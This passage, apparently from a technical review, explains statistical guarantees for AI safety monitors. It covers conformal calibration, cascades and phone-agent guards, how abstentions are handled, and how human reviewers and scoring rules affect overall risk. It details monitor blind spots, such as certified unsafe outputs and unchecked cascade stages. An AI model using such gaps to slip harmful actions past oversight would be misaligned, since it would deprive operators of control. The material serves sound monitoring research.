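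Most of their experiments limit the false alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm. This protects users from interruptions but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches unsafe outputs, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any such limit. The experiments show how much a monitor can detect at a given limit.

The researchers compared the single threshold with e-valuator, a more complex monitor based on sequential hypothesis testing. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be if the output were unsuccessful than if it were successful, and it raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. They tested two versions on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 percent of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26 percent.

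The single threshold did about as well as e-valuator, the more complex monitor. With the high-probability guarantee, it detected about as many wrong solutions as the version of e-valuator with a comparable guarantee, and it detected them about halfway through the solution, much earlier than e-valuator did. The other version of e-valuator detected the most wrong solutions at strict false-alarm limits, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded the limits of 5 and 10 percent. That version has the stricter guarantee in theory, but the guarantee requires the true ratio, which the software has to estimate.

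The quality of the verifier made a larger difference. At a false-alarm target of about 30 percent, the monitor detected over 90 percent of Mistral's wrong solutions when it used a trained verifier, but only about half when it used Mistral's own word probabilities. With Llama Guard as the verifier, detection stayed below 80 percent on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The guarantee on false alarms held in all these cases, so an operator could not tell a good verifier from a poor one by the guarantee alone.

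Schirmer and colleagues also limit the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses. They know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models with such a guarantee. They calibrate on unsafe outputs only and choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit. The limit held in the mathematics test, but a strict limit led to many false alarms, especially for Claude.

### A monitor for agents that use a phone

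*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which actions an agent may carry out on a phone. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some text, and a model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action on the current screen. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

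The loss in Feng and colleagues' formula is 1 when an action is both harmful and executed, and it is averaged over all proposed actions, so the guarantee limits overall false assurance. However, they explain a 1 percent budget as meaning that, on average, no more than 1 percent of "autonomous actions" are harmful, which describes the false assurance rate.

The two rates differ little when the phone executes most actions. In a test with 1,075 proposed actions and a 5 percent budget, the phone executed 89.95 percent of them, and 2.42 percent of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed. That works out to 26 harmful actions among 967 executed, a false assurance rate of 2.7 percent. On a separate set of 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, the two rates were 4.37 and 5.34 percent, so only the first would meet a 5 percent limit.

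Feng and colleagues consider the calibrated threshold the best of those they tried because it executes the most actions within the budget. Converting their percentages to counts gives a less favourable picture:

| Threshold | Executed | Harmful and executed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 967 | 26 |

Moving from 0.5 to the calibrated threshold adds 45 executed actions, of which 20 are harmful. Few users would accept that exchange if the actions included payments. The method finds the most permissive threshold within the budget, as designed, but it does not test whether the additional actions justify the additional harm. An operator can add the cost rule as a separate check or choose a smaller budget.

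The 2.42 percent may also not be an independent check, because Feng and colleagues call the 1,075 actions a holdout set in one place and a calibration pool in another. A threshold will meet its target on the cases used to choose it.

### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose a monitor's true error rate is exactly α. The probability that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate that high with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

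*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

When α and δ are both 5 percent, the result is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases without an error. The table gives the minimum for other targets, with δ at 5 percent and no errors observed.

| Target (α) | On average | High probability, exact | High probability, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

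The on-average column uses the basic form of conformal risk control, so it applies to the missed share and overall false assurance but not to the false assurance rate. The last column shows why Hoeffding's bound is unsuitable for rare, serious harm.

The required number of cases is smallest when the sample contains no errors. A single error raises the exact requirement from 59 to 93 cases for a 5 percent target, and from 2,995 to about 4,700 for a 0.1 percent target.

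Which cases count towards *n* depends on the rate. For the false assurance rate, *n* is the number of certified outputs, which is usually large. For the missed share, *n* is the number of unsafe outputs. In setting C of the earlier invented example, the monitor certified 5,850 outputs, including two of the 100 unsafe ones. The 95 percent upper bound on the false assurance rate is about 0.11 percent. The bound on the missed share is much higher, at about 6.2 percent compared with an observed 2 percent, because it rests on only 100 cases.

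If 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, an operator has to label about 5,900 randomly sampled outputs to find 59 unsafe ones, and about 300,000 to find 2,995. Developers can write unsafe examples themselves, but then the guarantee covers only examples like the ones they thought of. The cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of the same jailbreak are closer to one case than to 59, since a monitor that misses one will probably miss most of the others.

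Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a monitor that had to abstain because it had too few independent cases. The monitor used the activations of an agent working in a web application to predict whether the agent would fail its task, and it ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874. But the calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates for measuring false alarms. Even a 10 percent limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so the procedure returned no usable threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms in the test, so Gao does not count their absence as a false-alarm rate of zero.

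### From a single step to a whole task

A monitor can make a mistake at each of an agent's many steps. If the false-alarm rate is *p* per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 5 percent per step, Gao gives a probability of 22.6 percent over five steps, 40.1 percent over ten and 64.2 percent over 20.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If each step has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps can be anywhere from 5 percent, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50 percent, if they never do. The per-step rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often users will be interrupted.

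Harmful actions also add up over a task. At CORA's measured rate of 2.42 harmful executed actions per 100 proposed actions, a ten-step task would contain 0.24 on average. If harmful actions occurred independently, about 22 percent of ten-step tasks would contain at least one.

Calibrating on whole tasks is better than calibrating on individual steps. To limit false alarms, the operator takes the most suspicious score from each safe task and sets the threshold from those scores. A 5 percent limit per task requires at least 59 independent tasks of any length. Meeting the same limit through a per-step guarantee would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5 percent per step, and therefore at least 585 independent steps. The operator would still have to assume that the steps within a task are independent. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting one false alarm per output, whichever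 step triggers it.

### How often a guarantee is possible

Kotte tested how often a guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers can be obtained in practice. The study covered 716 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target error rate between 5 and 20 percent. The tasks were answering questions and extracting information from text, not monitoring. Depending on the bound, between 51 and 80 configurations obtained a guarantee, with δ at 10 percent:

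| Bound | All 716 | 88 with low variance | 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when the losses vary little. The betting method starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, case by case, that the error rate is below the target. With a 20 percent target and the largest stake that Kotte allows, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.6. A threshold passes if the wealth reaches 10. If the true error rate were at or above the target, the bets would not be profitable on average, and the chance of ever reaching 10 would be at most 10 percent.

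The guarantees Kotte did obtain were reliable. Over five random splits of the data, only one of the 409 guarantees obtained by betting failed on the test cases. Most of the other configurations faced the abstention floor, because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed.

Some failures, however, happened because the calibration set was too small. On the task of extracting structured data as JSON, the average loss was only 3.3 percent. But 360 of the 600 examples were used for calibration, and Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound needs 600 for a 5 percent target, so the task would have failed even if every answer had been right. The scan could also start at a threshold that accepted as few as 20 cases, although the bound needs 150 for a 10 percent target, so some scans may have stopped before reaching a threshold that would have passed. An operator whose monitor gets no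 guarantee should therefore check whether the calibration set was large enough before blaming the monitor.

### The assumption behind every guarantee

All these guarantees assume that calibration cases and deployment cases are alike, and they can fail badly when the two differ. The high-probability bounds require more than exchangeability, as Gao notes. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable cases, but their proof treats the cases as independent draws from the same distribution.

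The labels must also be correct. If the people who label the calibration set overlook a type of unsafe output, the procedure counts any certificates for those outputs as correct. The measured error rate is then too low, and a larger calibration set only tightens the bound around it.

An operator can correct for some known differences between calibration and use. Feng and colleagues propose weighting calibration cases by how common each app is in use. If banking apps supply 10 percent of the calibration cases but 30 percent of the actions in use, each banking case counts three times as much as before. The correction works only if banking actions in use carry the same risks as those in the calibration set, and it cannot help with apps missing from that set.

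## What happens to an output that is not certified

A guarantee on certificates covers only the outputs the monitor certifies. The operator still needs a fallback for outputs that have no verdict, and abstaining is only as safe as that fallback.

Let *A* be the abstention rate, the share of all outputs that get no verdict. Let *e* be the fallback's error, meaning the share of those undecided outputs that are unsafe and get through anyway. If the operator blocks everything the monitor flags, the share of all outputs that are unsafe and get through is

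system risk = overall false assurance + *A* × *e*.

The formula leaves out the cost of blocking or delaying safe outputs, which the operator has to count separately.

In setting B of the earlier invented example, the monitor certified 12 unsafe outputs out of 10,000 and abstained on 1,000. Suppose that 40 of those 1,000 are unsafe: the 28 that setting A certified and 12 that it flagged. The system risk then depends heavily on the fallback:

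| What the operator does with the 1,000 | Unsafe outputs that get through the fallback | *e* | System risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds them all | 0 | 0% | 0.12% |
| Uses a reviewer who misses one unsafe output in ten | 4 | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| Uses a reviewer who misses half | 20 | 2% | 0.32% |
| Releases them all | 40 | 4% | 0.52% |

In setting A, where the monitor never abstains, 40 unsafe outputs get through, for a system risk of 0.40 percent. Abstaining and then releasing everything is therefore worse than guessing, because it lets through 12 unsafe outputs that the guesses would have stopped. The fallback must stop more than 12 of the 40 for abstaining to make the system safer.

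*e* must be estimated from outputs on which the monitor abstains, since these are usually harder than average. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that decides whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contain an animal and passes the uncertain ones to people. In past labelling, individual volunteers had been right about 96 percent of the time. But when the researchers showed 198 people a selection of the pictures the model had passed to humans, with no message about the model, they were right only 58.4 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 50 percent.

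An operator who relied on the volunteers' average would have expected an error rate of 4 percent instead of more than 40. The comparison is inexact because the participants were different people and the researchers chose pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. Still, the model was right on only 57.7 percent of all the pictures it passed on, so the selection was not unusually hard for it.

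### Which fallback suits which case

Holding an output works well when a mistake would be permanent and a delay would do little harm, for example when an agent tries to delete old backups overnight. It works badly for a reply in a live conversation. The operator also has to decide how a hold ends. If the operator sets the software to release held outputs that nobody has reviewed within a day, those outputs still go out unreviewed, only later.

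Releasing an output with a warning makes sense if the recipient can check it and wants it to be right. An analyst who gets a draft calculation marked "not verified" can redo it. The same warning on instructions for making a weapon does not prevent harm, because the recipient may be the person the monitor is supposed to stop. A warning is also useless when the output goes straight into another program that ignores warnings.

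A stronger monitor can help when a case is difficult only for the weaker monitor, such as harmless code in a rare programming language. It is less likely to help when the policy is unclear, because it can still only guess what the company would want. Those cases should go to the policy's owner.

These options can follow one another. An operator might hold a doubtful action, fetch the missing part of the log, run a stronger monitor on the complete record, and call a person only if that monitor also abstains.

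### Asking for more evidence

When a log breaks off halfway, the obvious fallback is to fetch the rest. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how well language models choose this option in medicine. They presented each of 50 synthetic patient cases with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its evidence, which gave 200 situations. In each, a model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of evidence, or hand the case to a clinician. The prompt did not indicate how much evidence was missing.

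The three models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence 80 percent of the time when it had a quarter of the record, and still did so half the time when it had the whole record and there was nothing left to ask for. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92 percent of cases when it had three quarters or all of the record. GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did.

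Yang and Wu also tested whether the evidence Qwen requested was useful. In the 105 situations where Qwen requested evidence and some remained, they revealed the requested item and, in a separate run, a random one. Qwen then made a diagnosis 67.6 percent of the time with the requested item and 57.1 percent with the random one. They call this difference inconclusive, and they found no reliable improvement in how often Qwen diagnosed correctly. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain, the version that could also request evidence avoided some wrong diagnoses but lost some correct ones.

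New evidence could make a monitor more likely to certify an output without making its certificates more accurate. An operator can check for this by measuring the false assurance rate separately for outputs certified after a request for more evidence. The operator also needs another fallback for requests that nobody can fulfil, which would have been a large share of cases for Qwen.

Models also often fail to detect that evidence is missing. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested them on psychiatric cases and explicitly allowed them to abstain. Most models still diagnosed over 60 percent of the cases that experts considered to have too little evidence, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90 percent. Mistral-3.1-24B made this mistake less often, but it abstained on nearly 60 percent of the cases that had enough evidence. The fixed list of required evidence suggested earlier would avoid relying on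 the model to decide whether evidence is missing.

### Passing the case to a stronger monitor

In a cascade, each monitor decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a cascade with a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. Its judges compared two summaries or two chatbot answers and predicted which one most people would prefer; they did not look for unsafe outputs. The judges were, in order, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. All three are now old, but the method works with any models.

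The researchers measured a judge's confidence by running it up to five times on the same pair, usually with different examples of past human choices in the prompt. They averaged the probabilities from these runs, so confidence was low when the runs disagreed. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 21.7 to 9.5 percent.

They then set a threshold for each judge:

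1. Collect a calibration set of pairs with known human preferences. Most experiments used 500.
2. Apply the scan described earlier to the cheapest judge, with the exact binomial bound and a target α for its rate of disagreement with people.
3. Remove the pairs that this judge would decide, and calibrate the next judge on the remaining ones.
4. Continue until the last judge has a threshold. The cascade abstains on whatever that judge leaves undecided.

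If the operator accepts a 10 percent chance that the guarantee fails, each of the three judges is allowed a third of that chance. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. With at least 90 percent probability, the cascade therefore disagrees with people on at most a share α of the cases it decides.

Jung and colleagues use one calibration set for all the judges, although the pairs left for the second judge depend on a threshold that they chose with the same labels. Their proof does not address this dependence. In 1,000 random divisions of the data, however, the cascade met its target about as often as promised:

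| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Share of all cases decided | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Share of decisions by Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| Share of decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo | 28.2% | 58.8% |
| Share of decisions by GPT-4-turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Whether the cascade saves money depends on what it is compared with. When GPT-4 judged every pair of chatbot answers once, it agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time. A cascade that ran each judge once decided 60.9 percent of the pairs, agreed with people on 85.2 percent of those, and cost about a third less. With five runs per judge, the cascade decided 63.2 percent of the pairs but cost 2.85 times as much as the single GPT-4 pass. The researchers report a saving of roughly 40 percent for this version, relative to running GPT-4 five times on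 every pair. These cost figures cover only payments for OpenAI's models, so they leave out Mistral-7B and the cost of dealing with the undecided pairs.

More than a third of the chatbot comparisons remained undecided, and people found these cases harder too. With a target of 90 percent, on average, 81.5 percent of human labellers chose the majority answer when the cascade abstained, compared with 90.2 percent when it decided.

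These figures give a rough idea of the error rate of the whole workflow. With the 85 percent target and five runs per judge, the cascade decided 63.2 percent of the pairs and disagreed with people on 14.2 percent of those. If one person judged the remaining 36.8 percent and matched the majority 81.5 percent of the time, the total error rate would be

0.632 × 14.2% + 0.368 × 18.5% = 15.8%.

The workflow would miss a 15 percent error target even though the cascade met it on the cases it decided.

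### What changes when the cascade looks for rare harm

Unsafe outputs are much rarer than disagreements about which summary is better. Under the error penalties used earlier, a monitor should certify an output only when the risk is below 0.2 percent. A first monitor that uses little compute can usually establish, at most, that an output is very probably safe, so it makes sense to have it certify those outputs and pass the rest to the next layer. OpenAI's layered system works roughly this way.

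This arrangement makes an expensive monitor affordable. If a guard model would double the cost of running the monitored model by checking every output, it would add only about 5 percent to that cost when the first stage passes it 5 percent of outputs.

The weakness of a cascade is that it stops checking an output once the first stage certifies it. If a probe in that stage certifies 10 percent of the unsafe outputs, the cascade misses at least those, however good its last monitor is. The operator can estimate this loss by checking a random sample of certified outputs, similar to OpenAI's sample of unflagged traffic.

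A long cascade also needs many labelled cases. Suppose an operator wants a false assurance rate of at most 1 percent at each of three stages, with an overall confidence of 95 percent. Each stage then needs at least 408 certified calibration cases with no errors, compared with 299 for a single monitor. If the first two stages decide 95 percent of the traffic, the operator has to label at least 8,160 randomly sampled outputs before the last stage receives 408, and more if the last stage does not certify all of them.

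### When a clinician gets the undecided case

Developers often use past data to estimate how well a person and an AI will perform together, assuming that when the AI abstains, people will decide as if there were no AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. About 70 percent were senior physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

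The researchers prepared 45 cases from the records of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and each clinician read nine of them. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) were contributing to the illness, and then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. In place of each withheld prediction, the screen showed "the model defers to you".

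The researchers chose by hand 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each patient) to withhold. The model was right on only 10 percent of these, compared with 91 percent of the others, which both groups saw. This makes the tool far better at abstaining than a real one is likely to be, but it let the researchers study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the abstention signal.

The main results concern the conditions behind those 28 predictions:

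| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses (when the condition was present) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses (when it was absent) | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop in accuracy when clinicians saw wrong predictions is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Withholding the predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy and brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level. An appendix to the paper gives 63, 53 and 62 percent for the first row, which is the same pattern.

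When the AI abstained, clinicians missed 42 percent of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 percent when there was no AI, a statistically significant relative increase of 35 percent. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, a relative increase of 18 percent that could have been due to chance. Much of this change does not show in overall accuracy, because the clinicians also made fewer false diagnoses.

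Clinicians always saw the "no AI" cases first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the increase in missed treatments compared with those cases. The comparison between the two groups with AI does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The study was also an online survey in which no patient was at risk, and clinicians may be more careful on a ward.

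Hiding the AI completely would also have led to fewer correct treatment decisions on the conditions where the model was mostly right. On those conditions, clinicians chose correctly 76 percent of the time without AI, 81 percent when they saw every prediction, and 83 percent in the group whose tool sometimes abstained.

An operator can use the formula for system risk to see how much such a change would matter. If reviewers missed 31 percent of the 40 undecided unsafe outputs in setting B, the system risk would be about 0.24 percent, and if they missed 42 percent, it would be 0.29 percent. Clinicians' error rates will not carry over to people who review AI outputs, but an operator could make the same mistake by measuring how well reviewers work on their own and then putting them behind a monitor that changes how they decide.

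### Why "no verdict" can read as "nothing found"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it. This could have happened even though the group with the abstaining tool had to confirm, before seeing any AI output, that a deferral meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". People may accept this definition and still react differently when they are working through a case. They are used to everyday alarms, where silence is reassuring: a quiet smoke detector normally means there is no smoke.

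The layout may also have contributed. The screen still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, and those conditions may have come to mind more easily than the one with no score. A monitor that reports "fraud: safe, cyberattack: safe, biology: no verdict" could have the same effect on a reviewer.

The researchers also consider a less intuitive possible explanation, that clinicians switched to slower, more analytical thinking when the AI abstained. Some research links this kind of thinking to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). The experiment cannot determine which explanation is right.

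Telling people that a model has abstained can also improve their accuracy. In a study by Bondi and colleagues, every participant judged some wildlife pictures with no message, some with the words "AI model deferred", some with the model's prediction, and some with both. Accuracy was 58.4 percent with no message and 61.9 percent with the deferral message alone. The researchers believe that the deferral message made participants realise a picture was hard and concentrate more.

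Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2 percent to 57.8 percent. On pictures that the model had misjudged, those who saw only its prediction were right just 41.9 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people tended to find the same pictures difficult as the model did. When the model was right, people often agreed with it already, so its prediction could improve few answers.

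This suggests telling reviewers that the monitor abstained, without revealing which verdict it rated more likely. The monitor can still give its reason, such as "the results of 12 commands are missing", which directs the reviewer to the problem. A message like "no verdict, 40 percent likely to be unsafe" would give the reviewer an estimate that was too unreliable for the monitor to act on.

But the evidence is too mixed to settle on one wording for every workflow. The tool in the clinical experiment also displayed a notice that it was abstaining and hid its prediction, and clinicians missed more treatments than they had without AI. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact findings to hold for other tasks or levels of reviewer expertise. An operator therefore needs to test a message on the people who will use it, and to count missed unsafe outputs separately from unnecessary blocks.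 Requiring reviewers to record a reason before releasing an undecided output may also help, though neither experiment tested this.

### A hundred reviewer-hours a day

Human review takes many people even at a low abstention rate. If a system produces 100,000 outputs a day and the monitor abstains on 2 percent, reviewers get 2,000 cases. At three minutes each, those cases take 100 hours. If each person can do six hours of careful review a day, the operator needs 17 people every day.

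Small changes in the abstention rate matter at this scale. At 2.5 percent there are 2,500 cases, and the same team either leaves 500 of them for the next day or reviews each in 2.4 minutes instead of three. The monitor's own statistics include neither the backlog nor the shorter reviews. The backlog turns the fallback into a hold that keeps getting longer, and shorter reviews probably raise *e*.

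Reviewers can also seem more reliable than they are. Suppose 4 percent of the undecided outputs are unsafe, as in the example above. A reviewer who released all 2,000 cases without reading them would be right 96 percent of the time but let through 80 unsafe outputs a day. To detect this, the operator can add known unsafe outputs to the queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

A stronger monitor between the first one and the reviewers would shorten the queue, but it would reduce review time by a smaller percentage than it reduced the number of cases, because the remaining cases would be the harder ones that neither monitor could settle. If it settled 80 percent of the 2,000 cases, 400 would remain. Reviewing those would take 20 hours at three minutes each, but 67 hours at ten minutes each.

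Bondi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they estimated how much work their system would save. Their model sent 1 percent of pictures, or about 1,000 a month, to people, who would need at most three hours to review them. They compare this with 302 hours for reviewing all 109,000 pictures, which assumes about ten seconds per picture, although they estimate one second for an easy one. If nearly all the pictures are easy, reviewing everything would take closer to 30 hours, so the saving would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

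An operator with a limited number of reviewers can set a maximum abstention rate. One method tries different ranges of scores on which the model could abstain, and keeps the range that gives the highest accuracy for people and model together without exceeding that rate. For a monitor, the operator would minimise system risk instead of maximising accuracy.

A limit based on ordinary traffic will not hold on days when a new product, a broken log or an attacker flooding the queue produces more cases than reviewers can handle. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens to the excess. If the software releases whatever nobody has reviewed by the end of the day, *e* rises towards the share of undecided outputs that are unsafe.

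### Judging the whole workflow

A test of the monitor alone cannot show whether the fallback works or how much review it requires. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose READY, a Scale AI framework for testing an AI agent together with its oversight policy, the rule that determines when a person steps in.

The operator first chooses how reliable the whole workflow must be and which oversight policies to consider. READY runs the agent on sample cases, estimates the reliability and cost of each policy, and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. It then fixes that policy and tests it on cases that played no part in the choice. If no policy meets the target, the agent does not qualify.

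The researchers applied READY to 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence. The oversight policy determines which answers the organisation accepts and which go to a clinician.

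Two agents had nearly the same accuracy on their own but needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Reliability target for the workflow | 76% | 76% |
| Share of cases that need human review | 39.2% | 29.6% |

For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would require 392 reviews and Sonnet 5 would require 296. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would see no meaningful difference.

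The policy requires a surprisingly large amount of review for such a modest target. If reviewers never made mistakes, they could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.8 to 76 percent by checking a random 12 percent of its answers. The policy needs more than three times as many reviews, so other factors must account for the difference, such as the safety margin for the statistical test, reviewer errors, or confidence scores that are poor at identifying wrong answers. The percentages therefore depend on the oversight policy and the assumptions about reviewers, as well as on the agents.

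The agents in this study did the work themselves instead of judging another system's output, but an operator could test a monitor the same way. Average reliability would be a poor target because it counts a false certificate and an unnecessary block equally. READY also allows a separate limit on serious failures, which the operator could use to cap system risk while looking for the policy that needs the least review.

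When people review only finished work, READY can compare policies by replaying saved runs of the agent, which takes much less computation than running it again for every policy. The replay still needs an assumption about how reviewers will decide. Given the results of the clinician experiment, basing that assumption on people who worked without the AI would be risky. The operator should instead measure how the actual reviewers decide on cases where the monitor abstained, while showing them the same on-screen message they will see in use.

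## How to score a monitor that abstains

To compare two monitors on a labelled test, evaluators have to decide how to score abstentions. A monitor can maximize its score by always giving a verdict, even when it has to guess, if abstentions count as errors, or by always abstaining if they count as correct.

The table shows scores for settings A and B from the earlier invented example, and for a monitor that always abstains. As before, 40 of B's 1,000 undecided outputs are unsafe. The last row uses the earlier penalties of 1,000 for a false certificate, 10 for a wrong flag and 2 for an abstention.

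| Score | A: never abstains | B: abstains on 1,000 | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, abstentions count as errors | 96.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Accuracy, abstentions count as correct | 96.2% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy, abstentions left out | 96.2% | 98.2% | undefined |
| Total cost | 43,400 | 15,520 | 20,000 |

A wins in the first row, and the useless monitor wins in the second. Leaving abstentions out favours B here, but it would also favour a monitor that decided only ten easy cases. The total cost puts B first and the monitor that always abstains ahead of A. This makes sense if an abstention costs only 2, because sending everything to a reviewer would then cost less than accepting 40 false certificates. By this measure, a monitor that costs more than 20,000 on these outputs is not worth running.

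### Why guessing wins on most tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests teach language models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure.

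Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for invented facts won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

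Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *q* then has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95 percent sure would gain 0.5. (With a target of 75 percent the loss is 3 points, although the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.)

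Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to announce the penalty and build it into established benchmarks. If the penalty is not announced, a model that answers often and one that answers rarely may each score best under a different penalty, so the ranking depends on which penalty the designer chose. If it is announced, one model can score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Whether current models would adjust is an open question, and the small effect of different abstention rewards in the TruthRL experiments is not encouraging.

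This rule has the same fault as Chow's when applied to a monitor, because it penalises both kinds of error equally. A monitor's instructions should state separate targets for certifying and flagging.

A test can also score the probability that a monitor states, without asking for a verdict. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A monitor minimizes its average Brier penalty by reporting the probability it believes. For example, if an output has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.30 for stating 0, and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

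The Brier score isn't very useful near the certification threshold. The average extra penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error, so a monitor that states 0.001 when the true probability is 0.03 incurs an extra penalty of only about 0.0008, even though the error leads it to certify an output it should have abstained on.

### One set of bullets, three error rates

Forensic scientists have argued about the same problem for years. Firearms examiners compare the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result.

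For *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022), Monson, Smith and Peters recruited 173 American examiners, who made 8,640 comparisons. The researchers knew which gun had fired each item. Among 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns, the examiners reported 20 identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive results. Among 1,405 pairs from the same gun, they reported 1,076 identifications, 41 eliminations and 288 inconclusive results. The error rate depends on what happens to the inconclusive results:

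| Treatment of inconclusive results | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not errors | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Count as errors | 66.2% | 23.4% |

Monson and colleagues use the first treatment. Faigman et al. (2022), in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, call this treatment seriously misleading. They compare such a study to a true/false exam, in which "I don't know" is not a possible answer. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" instead of "elimination" can lower the measured rate of wrong eliminations without getting better at the comparison.

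But counting every inconclusive result as an error would also be wrong. Some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to tell whether they came from the same gun, and the FBI researchers deliberately chose guns and ammunition that made comparison hard. About 7 percent of the examiners also worked under laboratory policies that did not let them eliminate a bullet on its individual marks.

A rule that punished inconclusive results would encourage examiners to guess. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 commercial proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the known gun. On the three hard items, examiners still reported an identification 19.2 percent of the time and an inconclusive result about half the time. Leaving out the inconclusive results gives an error rate of 37 percent. A professional committee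 later asked some of the examiners what had gone wrong and learned that some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed.

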